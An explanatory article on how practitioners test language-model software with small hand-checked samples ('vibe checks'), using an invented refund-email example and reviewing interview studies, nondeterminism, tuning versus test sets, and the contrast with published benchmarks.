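# How practitioners test language models on a handful of hand-checked examples

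## A quick check, step by step

A quick check is an informal test of software built on a language model. The person building the software runs it on a few examples, reads the outputs and judges whether they are good enough. Practitioners often call this a "vibe check", and researchers now use the phrase too. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) lists vibe checks among the ten practices identified in interviews with 19 people who build such products. The survey in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) asked people about "vibe-testing", which it defined as trying a model on one's own tasks, including whether the model "feels" good to work with. The word "vibe" fits less well when a quick check ends in a number, such as 17 right out of 20, as many do. People may be tempted to draw firmer conclusions from a number than from a feeling.

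An online shop might want software that reads each customer email and outputs whether the customer is requesting a refund and, if so, for which order. One person, the builder, has an afternoon to get it working.

### The model and the prompt

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. A model's developer first trains it on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions, which it does poorly after pretraining alone.

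A prompt is the text the builder sends to the model. The shop's first version might be "Read the email below. Is the customer requesting a refund? Answer yes or no, and if yes give the order number." The software pastes the email underneath these instructions, and the model returns something like "Yes, 48213". When builders talk about changing the prompt, they mean changing the instructions, which are the same for every email.

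The model is not specific to refunds, and will sort job applications if given different instructions. Its training text included questions with answers, articles with summaries and sentences with translations, so a program that continues text well can do all of these jobs, and the prompt determines which one it does. The builder therefore doesn't have to train anything. They send text over the internet to a model run by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for each request. They can change the prompt in a minute, and a quick check is usually meant to test the prompt.

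### Why the same email can get two answers

Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* contrasts ordinary programs, which give one output for each input, with language models, which have several possible outputs for the same input. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it draws one token according to those probabilities. Suppose a customer writes "I want my money back for order 48213" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99. Nearly every run will produce "Yes". If the email is ambiguous and "Yes" gets only 0.6, about four runs in ten will produce a different answer.

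Many models have a setting called temperature that controls how often they pick less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but runs can still differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model a thousand times, at temperature 0, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many other customers' requests the server is handling at the time. When two tokens are almost tied, the last digits determine which one the software takes.

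This variation mostly affects borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it on several models and kinds of chip, and found little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, describes the same pattern for whole questions: at temperature 0, answers still change only on the few questions where two options are almost equally likely. The pattern is less clear in models that write out their reasoning before answering. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning and affect accuracy.

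Builders cannot always turn the temperature down. The programming site Real Python reports that Anthropic accepts only the default value on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting a temperature can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work and so a natural choice for sorting a shop's mail. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not offer the setting either, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the model three times on the same job, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements. Individual verdicts can therefore change even when the total holds steady, and on a set of only 20 emails the total may change too. A builder who counts 17 and runs the same prompt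 again might well count 16 or 18.

### From 17 to 19

The builder copies 20 emails from the shop's inbox into a spreadsheet, one per row, and writes the right answer beside each. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a guide on the engineer Eugene Yan's site, suggests a similar layout, with columns for the input, output and verdict. The builder runs the prompt on all 20 emails and marks each output pass or fail. A verdict given by a person is called a hand label. An output passes only if both halves are right, so "Yes" with the wrong order number fails. The builder counts 17 passes.

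The builder then reads the three failures. Suppose that in two of them the customer mentioned an older order besides the one they wanted refunded, and the output gave the older number. In the third, the customer asked how long refunds take, without requesting one, and the output was "Yes". The builder adds two sentences to the prompt, one about emails that mention several orders and one about general questions. They run the revised prompt on the same 20 emails and count 19 correct outputs.

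The score could have risen from 17 to 19 in two ways. The revised prompt may have fixed two of the three failures and changed no other results, or it may have fixed all three and failed on an email that the first prompt had handled. The total is the same in both cases, so the builder has to look at the rows.

The whole check takes perhaps an hour, and 20 examples is a normal size. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends spending half an hour on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures are a great start, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects that a small sample can detect.

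In practice, the set of examples usually grows during testing. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, demonstrates this in the course lesson *Evaluation Part I* with software that takes a shopper's question and returns a list of matching products. Ng starts with three questions and suggests editing the prompt until it handles all three. He then finds two more questions for which the model adds chatty text after the list, which the next program cannot easily process. He adds both questions to the set, and adds a sentence to the prompt that forbids extra text, along with a second worked example. He advises running the old questions again in case the change has broken one of them. By the time there are ten questions, reading every output has become tedious, so Ng uses a short program to compare each output with the right answer. Nine outputs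 match, and the tenth lists three games products instead of five.

### Four conclusions from two counts

Back at the shop, the builder has 17 out of 20 and 19 out of 20, or 85% and 95%. Each is a pass rate, the share of outputs judged right. (Since every email has one correct answer, "accuracy" would do as well.) The natural message to a manager is that the new prompt is 95% accurate, up from 85%, that it used to stumble on emails about two orders, and that the shop can switch it on for next month. That message contains four separate conclusions:

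- The revised prompt gets about 95% of emails right.
- The revised prompt is better than the first one.
- The typical mistake is to confuse two orders in the same email.
- The prompt will do about as well on next month's emails.

Any of them could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The 95% pass rate comes from a sample of 20 emails. The population is all the emails the software will receive in use, and the true pass rate is the share of them that the prompt would get right. People at the shop can only estimate that rate from a sample. The sample has to resemble the mail that arrives and be large enough, since a count out of 20 has a wide margin of error.

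A builder could work out whether the revised prompt is better than the first without knowing either prompt's true pass rate. The useful evidence, which the two totals don't show, is the list of emails on which the prompts got different verdicts and some idea of how often a verdict changes when the same prompt is run again.

To learn what kinds of mistake a prompt makes, a builder has to read the failures rather than count them. More failures give more evidence, so the builder might reasonably search the inbox for awkward emails. Those emails are a poor sample for estimating the true pass rate, because ordinary mail is less awkward. Three failures are enough to show that the first prompt could confuse two orders, but they are weak evidence that this is its typical mistake.

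Even a bigger sample of this month's emails may not represent next month's, because the shop may hold a sale or change the format of its order numbers. The model can change too. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. A shop that relied on that model had two months to move to another and would have to redo its counts on the new one.

### The test set that prompting made easy to skip

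Before language models, machine learning teams had a routine for keeping some of these questions separate. A team that wanted to sort refund emails would collect thousands of them, have people label each one, and split them into three sets. Training adjusted the model's internal numbers until its answers on the training set matched the labels. The team used the development set to choose between versions of the model. They used the test set only at the end, to score the model on emails that had played no part in building it. As Ng points out in *Beyond Test Sets*, a letter to readers from May 2023, a team that already needs 10,000 labelled examples for training will not much mind labelling another 1,000 for testing. Prompting removed the training run, and with it the reason for collecting the 10,000. A builder can now write a prompt in minutes and see it work on three examples, so labelling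 1,000 emails to test it would take far longer than writing the prompt.

The builder is still fitting the prompt to the examples, which is easy to overlook because there is no training run. Assuming the builder wrote the first prompt before reading the 20 emails, those emails had not influenced it when the builder counted 17. The builder then read three of the emails and rewrote the prompt to suit them. This made all 20 a tuning set, meaning examples whose results the builder uses to change or choose the prompt. Unlike the 17, the 19 therefore probably overstates somewhat how well the prompt works. In the course lesson, Ng first calls the ten questions a test set, then corrects this to "development set, because we're actually tuning to this". hamel.dev makes the same point about prompts for automated graders, programs that give the verdict in place of a person, noting that information from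 the examples gets into a prompt through the builder's decisions, even if the builder never pastes an example into it.

The remedy is a held-out set of examples that the builder uses only for a final score. At the shop, this could be another batch of emails that the builder does not open until they have finished editing.

Ng does not think every team needs a test set. The letter describes, with approval, teams that write a prompt, run it on live data without acting on the results, and let it start making real decisions if it does well. They collect test data only afterwards, if at all. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists as mistakes, in one entry, waiting until release to build any tests and relying on "it seems like it's working". The two disagree less than they seem to, since a trial run on live data is also a kind of test if somebody reads the results. Ng also says that a ten-example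 set "is not statistically valid for almost anything", but that a handful of tricky examples is surprisingly good at getting a team to an effective prompt. Both can be true because a few examples can help a team improve a prompt without being enough to measure how well it works.

Where mistakes can do real harm, as in healthcare or finance, Ng does want a rigorous test set before the software makes any decisions. The shop may or may not be such a case. If a clerk checks every refund before the money goes out, a wrong answer wastes a minute of the clerk's time. If the software pays refunds by itself, the builder has a much better reason to open that second folder first.

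## What studies of working teams have found

The refund shop is invented, but several research groups have asked people who build real products how they check those products. Van der Maden and colleagues give the fullest account of quick checks. Between February and May 2025, they held 19 interviews with researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketers at firms ranging from fewer than five people to the Fortune 500. One interviewee worked on software that writes up conversations between doctors and patients, and another on a voice interface for cars. Most interviewees, like the shop's builder, used models that other companies had trained.

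Four of the ten activities these people described are ways of judging outputs. Seventeen people collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts who reviewed outputs, 13 ran automated tests and 12 did quick checks. The other six activities support the judging, such as choosing what to measure or persuading managers to pay for it. Thirteen people worked with colleagues to agree on what they were evaluating. One learned in such a meeting that the designers and the AI engineers had been talking about different things. Only six kept records of their methods for later projects.

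### Inside a quick check

Most of the 12 participants struggled to explain what they do in a quick check, and several mentioned gut feeling. Only three could describe it clearly.

A designer working on a creative-writing assistant had the most orderly check. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters in what she called a gigantic spreadsheet. For each output, she judged whether it would sound like a real person if said out loud, and whether it would sound like the character she had in mind. She then gave it a mark (out of ten, as far as she remembered) and looked at which prompt was doing best. She still said that the result was "based on vibes". The shop's method also uses a spreadsheet, a verdict on each output and a comparison of prompts, but it checks outputs against a column of right answers, which her task did not have.

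Others used quick checks to find out what to look for. A researcher on an educational platform tried to work out why he liked or disliked particular outputs, and listed the reasons. He later had a language model use the list to evaluate new outputs. He found its examples of strong and weak passages more useful than numerical scores, and made the final decision himself. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement tried some prompts by hand to get an idea of what a relevant answer might look like. He then generated many more outputs with different prompts, models and settings for users to rate in a spreadsheet.

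For *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had built software around prompts, and 13 of them judged outputs by hand. One tested a voice memo summariser by talking to a phone for ten minutes and checking whether the summary made sense. Another ran a prompt on three or four examples at first, then on 50 to 100 once there was a proper setup for it.

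Some quick checks cover far more than a handful of examples. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five practitioners in Korean. On one team, three developers typed in queries and read the logs in sessions of an hour or two. They tried about 100 queries in total and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. The practitioners counted results carefully when they wanted more confidence or had to show numbers to a client or manager. One said that human review was feasible only about once a month, so a prompt could go through many revisions between careful counts.

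A quick check can mislead even someone who reads every output carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that people without expertise in AI generalised from single outputs when they tried to write prompts. At the shop, this would mean seeing one right answer to an email about two orders and concluding that the prompt can handle such emails. Experienced developers make a milder version of the same mistake. One developer interviewed by Liang and colleagues said that a prompt can seem really good and then turn out to be terrible on different inputs. Eight had seen a prompt get worse while they were working on it, often because the model stopped following some of the old requirements when they added new ones. The shop's builder, who has just added two sentences to the prompt, is running this risk.

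The reader's taste can also differ from the user's. In the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, the researcher working on the car interface described think-aloud sessions in which the model sometimes did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff took this for a bug, but the user was delighted. Ratings from users solve part of this problem, but a team can't tell from a thumbs-down on a legal answer which of several possible mistakes the user noticed. Some teams therefore added a menu of likely complaints.

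### The results-actionability gap

Seventeen of the 19 people had trouble turning results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this problem the results-actionability gap and give two main causes for it.

Verdicts on a model's output are often too vague to act on. A small team asked various people to try its chatbot, and a young Black woman told them that it seemed patronizing. The team had not noticed this and accepted that they needed to address it, but it was much less clear how. They could have changed the tone, shortened the answers, rewritten the character that the prompt gave the chatbot, or rearranged the whole conversation.

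The other cause is that a bad result can have many sources. Many products search a collection of documents and give the model what they find, along with the user's question. If the answer is wrong, the fault may lie in the prompt, the model, the temperature or the search. One data scientist said it may lie in a combination of six such things, and that the team then has to develop a separate set of tests to find it. Another interviewee pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if you don't know what caused it.

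Some teams collected scores without any plan for using them. One measured groundedness, meaning how well the source documents support an answer. When a researcher there asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best reply she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether bad scores could lead them to withdraw the product. In other cases, results arrived so late that the team released the product anyway, with known faults it would probably never fix.

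Developers had described the difficulty of fixing prompts before it had a name. In the 2024 interviews by Liang and colleagues, one developer said they did not know what to change in a prompt to get the desired output. Six made more or less random changes until something worked, and eight said their changes did not always fix the error.

The builder of the refund prompt could tell what to change from the three failed rows, because each output is short and sits next to the right answer. The score of "17 out of 20" did not show this. Finding what to change would be harder if the software first looked up the customer's orders in a database and passed them to the model. A wrong order number might then come from the lookup, and no rewording of the prompt would fix it. The builder would have to see what the model had received as well as what it returned.

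Van der Maden and colleagues recommend that teams change one thing at a time, measure the effect and record whether they kept the change. They also suggest listing, for each part of the system, its most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what they could adjust. The researchers drew this advice from teams that seemed to be coping better, and did not test it. Changing one thing at a time is sensible, but with only 20 examples, a small edit may change no verdicts, or fewer than rerunning the same prompt does.

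### How common quick checks are

People were reading outputs by hand well before prompting became popular. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who worked on text-generating programs and surveyed 61, half of whom worked only in academia. Of those surveyed, 77% always or often examined outputs themselves, but only 38% of that group, about 18 people, regularly used a formal method. One interviewee described reading a lot of samples and choosing the version that seemed better overall. Even so, 71% of respondents considered inspection by practitioners reliable, compared with 50% for automatic metrics, which are scores that a program computes, for example by matching the words of an output against a reference text.

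In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied product teams at Microsoft. They interviewed 26 people and then emailed a survey to 12,878 who had contributed to code that used language models. Only 332 people replied, fewer than 3%, and 182 of them went on to the questions about language models. Among this group, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, and 46.5% said teams chose their metrics ad hoc. About half had tried using a language model as an automated grader, but only 29.6% had set up tests that ran on a schedule.

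Later work has misreported these figures. Van der Maden and colleagues write that the Microsoft teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original, 76.6% is a share of respondents, and 36.3% is the share who reported that teams lacked proper mechanisms or evaluated inconsistently. The mistake is easy to make because the original puts the word "adoption" beside every percentage, including those for problems.

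A more recent survey covers agents, meaning software in which a model carries out several steps and can use tools. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) collected 306 responses between July and October 2025 and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in live use or in a pilot. All the questions were optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% had people check outputs and 52% used automated graders, with many using both.

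The same researchers also interviewed teams about 20 deployed systems. Fifteen of those teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The shop's spreadsheet is a small curated set, so the builder has something most of those teams lacked. Such a set can take a lot of work to make in other fields, and some teams in regulated industries needed months to collect and label the data.

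| Study | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 61 people, mostly researchers | 77% always or often examine outputs by hand |
| Nahar and colleagues | Up to 182 Microsoft staff | 76.6% report manual effort |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 interviewees | 13 (65%) judge outputs by hand |
| van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviewees | 12 (63%) describe quick checks |
| Pan and colleagues | 31 people with deployed agents | 74% have people check outputs |

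The percentages are close, but they measure different things. The 74% for agents includes experts and customers who check the work of a system already in use, which is very different from a builder reading 20 outputs in an afternoon. The 12 interviewees are those who mentioned quick checks in a fairly open conversation, and some of the other seven may do them every day without thinking of them as evaluation.

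Small samples also make these findings uncertain. Even if the 19 interviewees had been a random sample of practitioners, 12 out of 19 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 41% to 81%. The researchers found them through professional networks, social media and conferences, and acknowledge that this may favour people already interested in evaluation. The Microsoft survey is much bigger, but the few who replied may differ from the many who didn't. Some of the non-response is harmless, because the researchers deliberately emailed many people who might not work on language models. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their numbers as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

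Interviews are much better at identifying practices and problems than at measuring how common they are. If one practitioner in five does something, there is only about a 1.4% chance that a random sample of 19 would include nobody who does it. With a sample of five, as in the Korean study, the chance is about a third. For the results-actionability gap, a count of 17 out of 19 would put the true share above roughly two thirds, again assuming a random sample. It seems safe to say that the gap is common, but much less safe to say that 63% of practitioners do quick checks.

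### A stage to outgrow, or a lasting method

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this manual checking. Nahar and colleagues list it among the challenges teams face and describe it as labor-intensive and inefficient. They report that some teams avoid automation to move quickly and later regret it. On this view, teams rely on quick checks until they have something better.

Lee and Kahng make the most detailed case for moving beyond a handful of hand-checked examples. A builder can change a prompt in seconds, but a careful evaluation takes far longer, so most changes get only a quick check. The team then has no steady evidence of whether its changes are helping, and nobody can recall how 100 outputs looked last week. Lee and Kahng propose a test set that grows with each failure, as Ng's did in the course lesson, but with a note on why each output was wrong. Whenever the prompt changes,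 an automated grader marks the new outputs, using the builder's earlier verdicts as examples, and the builder corrects the grader's mistakes. Compared with a baseline in a trial with 16 people, this method led to more detailed prompts, larger test sets and model behaviour closer to what the participants intended.

Van der Maden and colleagues think that quick checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, which researchers should support rather than try to replace. They offer four reasons:

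- Developers train models to be broadly capable, while a product team needs reliability at one job and usually can't retrain the model, so it has to devise its own tests.
- Outputs vary from run to run, and there is often no agreed right answer to compare them with.
- Familiar metrics often fail to track what users experience, and don't show the team what to do next.
- New evaluation tools take so long to learn that teams doubt they are worth it.

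They count Zhou and colleagues among those who see manual checking as temporary, and quote a remark from that study about everyone being in an "in-between phase". But the person who made the remark was talking about automatic metrics and the habit of using every metric available. Zhou and colleagues do criticise informal reading, partly because practitioners may not resemble the people who will use the system. They ask practitioners to be explicit about how they do it, which practitioners could do even if manual checking were permanent.

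The lack of a right answer is the most convincing of the four reasons, because somebody then has to decide what counts as good, and people's standards can shift as they read the outputs (researchers call this criteria drift). The first reason is a good argument for collecting your own examples, but a program could still mark the outputs. The last reason could fade if tools get easier to learn.

The researchers also point out that studies of different people over several years keep finding manual checking. This is not strong evidence that manual checking is necessary, because a habit can persist just because it takes little effort. Eleven of their own interviewees were trying to turn improvised checks into something reusable, and most had not got as far as they wanted. One called the team's current practice "not at all scientific". The researchers respond that people with quantitative training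 undervalue qualitative methods, which can also be rigorous. That may well be true, but none of these studies followed the same teams for years or compared the products of teams that kept to quick checks with those of teams that moved beyond them.

The two camps recommend similar practices. Van der Maden and colleagues also want teams to write down their criteria and make their checks more systematic, and Lee and Kahng's tool leaves the final verdict to a person. The camps still disagree about how much of the judging a program can eventually take over, and the answer probably depends on the task. Only one of the 19 interviewees in the 2025 study worked on classification, which is the refund prompt's task. Many of the others worked on conversations, summaries or stories, where "good" is harder to define. The designer with the gigantic spreadsheet will probably need to keep reading her characters'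 lines. The shop's builder could have a short program comparing order numbers by the end of the week, and would then need to read only the failures, plus a few passes to check the program.

Pan and colleagues suggest that human review could also last because teams design it into their products. In one of their cases, the agent recommends a repair to a computer system and an engineer carries it out. A clerk who approves each refund before the shop pays it would play the same role. Because this review safeguards individual decisions, the shop might want to keep it however thoroughly the builder had tested the prompt.

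## How a published benchmark differs from a quick check

The shop's builder had to choose a model before writing the first prompt, and may well have chosen it for its benchmark scores. A benchmark is a published, fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that people use to compare models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines it as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as a common framework. One of the best known is MMLU, which has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that company heads have recited their models' MMLU scores to shareholders.

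### The two tests, part by part

| | Published benchmark | The shop's quick check |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | A model in general | One product: a model with the shop's prompt and emails |
| Who picks the items | Researchers who have never seen the product | The builder |
| Scoring | Usually a program with an answer key | The builder's own reading |
| Number of items | Often hundreds or thousands | 20 |
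| Who can repeat it | Anyone, if the setup is public | Anyone with the spreadsheet and the prompt |
| Decision it serves | Which model or method is better | What to change in the prompt, and whether to switch it on |

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues studied how researchers build benchmarks. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. Researchers wrote at least some new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused items from older benchmarks for 42.6%, and generated items with language models for 31.2%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The shop's emails, by contrast, come from the real task, since the software will have to read messages just like them.

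For 81.3% of the benchmarks, at least part of the score came from exact matching, in which a program checks whether an answer is identical to the one in the key. The program can mark thousands of answers in seconds and always applies the same rule. But it may fail "Yes, order #48213" because the key has "Yes, 48213", even though the builder would readily accept that answer. Bean and colleagues warn that strict formats can themselves be hard for models, so a score may partly measure how well a model follows formatting instructions.

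Each item counts for much more in a small test than in a large one. Each email accounts for five percentage points of the shop's score, while each MMLU question accounts for less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Anyone can in principle repeat a benchmark, but companies often leave out the details needed to do so. During one week in September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that, going by the published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best model for coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that the comparison is so simple, because the companies said very little about the prompts, tools and sampling they used. A builder who saves the prompt, the model's name and all 20 outputs has a more repeatable test than those benchmarks, although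 few of the teams in the interview studies kept such records.

The two kinds of test also tend to serve different decisions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* revives Scriven's 1967 distinction between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something during development, and summative evaluation, which judges at the end whether it works. A formative score can be unreliable as long as it shows which changes help, but a summative score has to be meaningful in itself. The builder's move from 17 to 19 is formative, but telling a manager that the prompt is 95% accurate uses the same count as a summative score. People use benchmarks both ways too. Researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best previous score, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the "iron rule" of machine learning. This only requires the benchmark to rank the methods correctly.

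### Why a high score says little about refund emails

The builder counted 17 with one of the shop's prompts and 19 with the other, but both prompts ran on the same model. The model's benchmark scores were the same in both cases, so no benchmark could have shown which prompt was better.

Benchmarks also leave out everything else specific to the shop, such as how its customers write and what its order numbers look like. hamel.dev gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. Its makers need to know whether it picks the right order and whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives them little information about either, because the benchmark has no access to their systems.

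A model's score on one set of questions doesn't predict its score on another, even when the tasks are similar. Hardt's essay describes how researchers took models tested on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that dominated the 2010s, and later tested them on other datasets. Accuracy changed even when the datasets were similar, but the models mostly kept their rank order. The order held even on ImageNot, a dataset researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible. A model that scores 90% on MMLU could get 75% or 99% of refund emails right, but a model that scores well below it on many benchmarks is probably worse at the emails too.

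More recent evidence for this comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, in which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed about as well as two benchmarks of the same capability did. The researchers take this as a sign that the benchmarks may not measure separate things. That is a problem for anyone who wants to measure reasoning in particular, but it helps the shop, because a model that does well on most benchmarks is probably a strong reader in general. Benchmark scores are therefore a reasonable way to shortlist models. If every model on the list would get 19 or 20 of the emails right, the builder might as well choose by price.

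### What a public test adds

Suppose another shop reports 18 out of 20 for its own refund prompt. Nobody can tell which shop has the better software, because the other shop's customers may write more confusing emails. Two models can be compared if they answer the same 14,042 benchmark questions under the same conditions, and other people can add a third model to the comparison years later.

Publishing the items also lets outsiders find mistakes. BBQ, a test of social bias, is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks, so a good score may mainly show that a model reasons well. They could find this only because BBQ's questions and scoring rules are public, and they published their own models' answers so that others can check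 the analysis. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from September 2026, provides a method for working out which abilities each question in a benchmark measures.

Nobody audits the shop's spreadsheet, so if the builder typed the wrong order number into the answer column, a correct output will count as a failure until the builder happens to notice.

### When a model feels different from its scores

Many practitioners think benchmarks miss what matters in their work. *From Feelings to Metrics*, by Itay Itzhak and three colleagues, studies this impression through a survey, a collection of public model comparisons, and an experiment.

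The researchers recruited the survey's 51 respondents through social media. Nearly all had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of those who answered, 82% had tested models informally and 86% had encountered a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores would suggest. One such experience is enough for a yes, and people who use AI every day have had many chances to have one, so the 86% is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it sounds. When the researchers asked what benchmarks fail to measure, respondents most often chose how well a model fits their workflow and style. But when asked how they judge outputs in their informal tests, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% workflow fit.

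The researchers then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news sites. Each one named a specific model, described at least one thing the writer had asked it to do, and gave an opinion of the result. In an example from the site Tom's Guide, the reviewer had two models explain something to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking, and read the answers side by side. The researchers used two language models to pull out such passages and checked them by hand. (They had picked those two models, they admit, by vibe-testing.)

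The researchers concluded that people personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer, while a benchmark fixes both. Because the researchers chose the 40 comparisons for variety, the collection shows what people do but not how often.

The experiment tested whether this adaptation changes which model comes out ahead. The researchers took 100 short programming problems from each of two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem as that user might have put it, keeping the task the same. As a control, the researchers made neutral rewrites, which changed the wording without adding anything about the user. Pairs of models then answered all three versions. If only one model's code passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise, language models judged which answer would suit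 the user better.

One pairing set GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model that is also from OpenAI. GPT-5.1 won these shares of the comparisons on MBPP+:

| Invented user | Original problems | Neutral rewrites | Personalised rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

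On the original problems, the stronger model, GPT-5.1, won only 3% of the time when the user was a beginner. Both models' code passed the tests on roughly 94% of these problems, so their ordinary benchmark scores would have been close, and the judges were mostly choosing between two correct answers. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its solution at length, as a tutor would. The judges were told that the user was a beginner, but the original problems didn't mention it. When the prompt did, GPT-5.1 adjusted its answers and usually won. Neutral rewrites barely changed the results, so rewording alone can't explain the effect.

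The 0.77 is much less certain than the pattern because two of the three judges in this pairing were the contestants themselves. GPT-5.1 had also written the personalised prompts. Hardt warns that language models are biased judges in their own favour. When the researchers excluded the contestants' votes, the beginner figure was still 0.72, but it came from the votes of one small model, Qwen3-14B, and the advanced developer's figure fell to 0.40. In another variant, where a different model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was not a judge, GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose only from 0.04 to 0.40. That is still a big rise, but GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two remaining judges, stayed ahead.

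Across the whole experiment, two judges agreed on 78% of comparisons. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.39, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers also asked six graduate students to judge 32 comparisons. The students agreed well with the models on the 24 that used original problems, but agreement was low on the eight that used personalised problems, and the researchers call that result inconclusive. None of the 32 came from the pairing of GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, so no person checked the jump from 0.03 to 0.77.

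The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the model that does best on a benchmark's own wording may not be best for a particular user, but little evidence about what real beginners would prefer. The effect varies between models. For the beginner, Qwen3-32B won 54% of its comparisons with a smaller model from the same family, both before and after personalisation. Taste matters less in the refund task, because an order number is either right or wrong. If the shop later wanted the model to write replies to customers, the builder would have much more reason to distrust a ranking made with somebody else's prompts.

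### Faults of benchmarks and faults of quick checks

Many benchmarks have the same weaknesses as a quick check, even though careful researchers build them. Bean and colleagues examined benchmarks mainly for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

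The refund check mostly avoids this problem, because the builder wants to know whether the software can read refund emails and tests it on refund emails. The designer who wanted her characters to sound like real people has to decide what that means before she can measure it with a mark out of ten.

Poor sampling affects both kinds of test. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers. A builder who copies the 20 newest emails runs a similar risk. If they all arrived on a Monday morning after a sale, they may be unlike the rest of the month's mail.

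Published benchmarks and quick checks also both tend to report only a score. Just 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks included statistical tests or any estimate of uncertainty. The omission matters more in a check of 20 emails, where chance alone can move the score by several points, but researchers also need error bars when they compare two models that are half a point apart.

These percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and it stops at 2024, so current practice may be better or worse.

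Another shared fault is reusing the same items. Like the builder with the tuning set, researchers keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark. Hardt recounts that statisticians advised researchers to lock the test set away, but they put it on the internet for everyone to use. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove a decade of progress anyway. Rankings on ImageNet held up despite this reuse, but that gives the builder little reassurance, since ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images and the spreadsheet has 20 rows.

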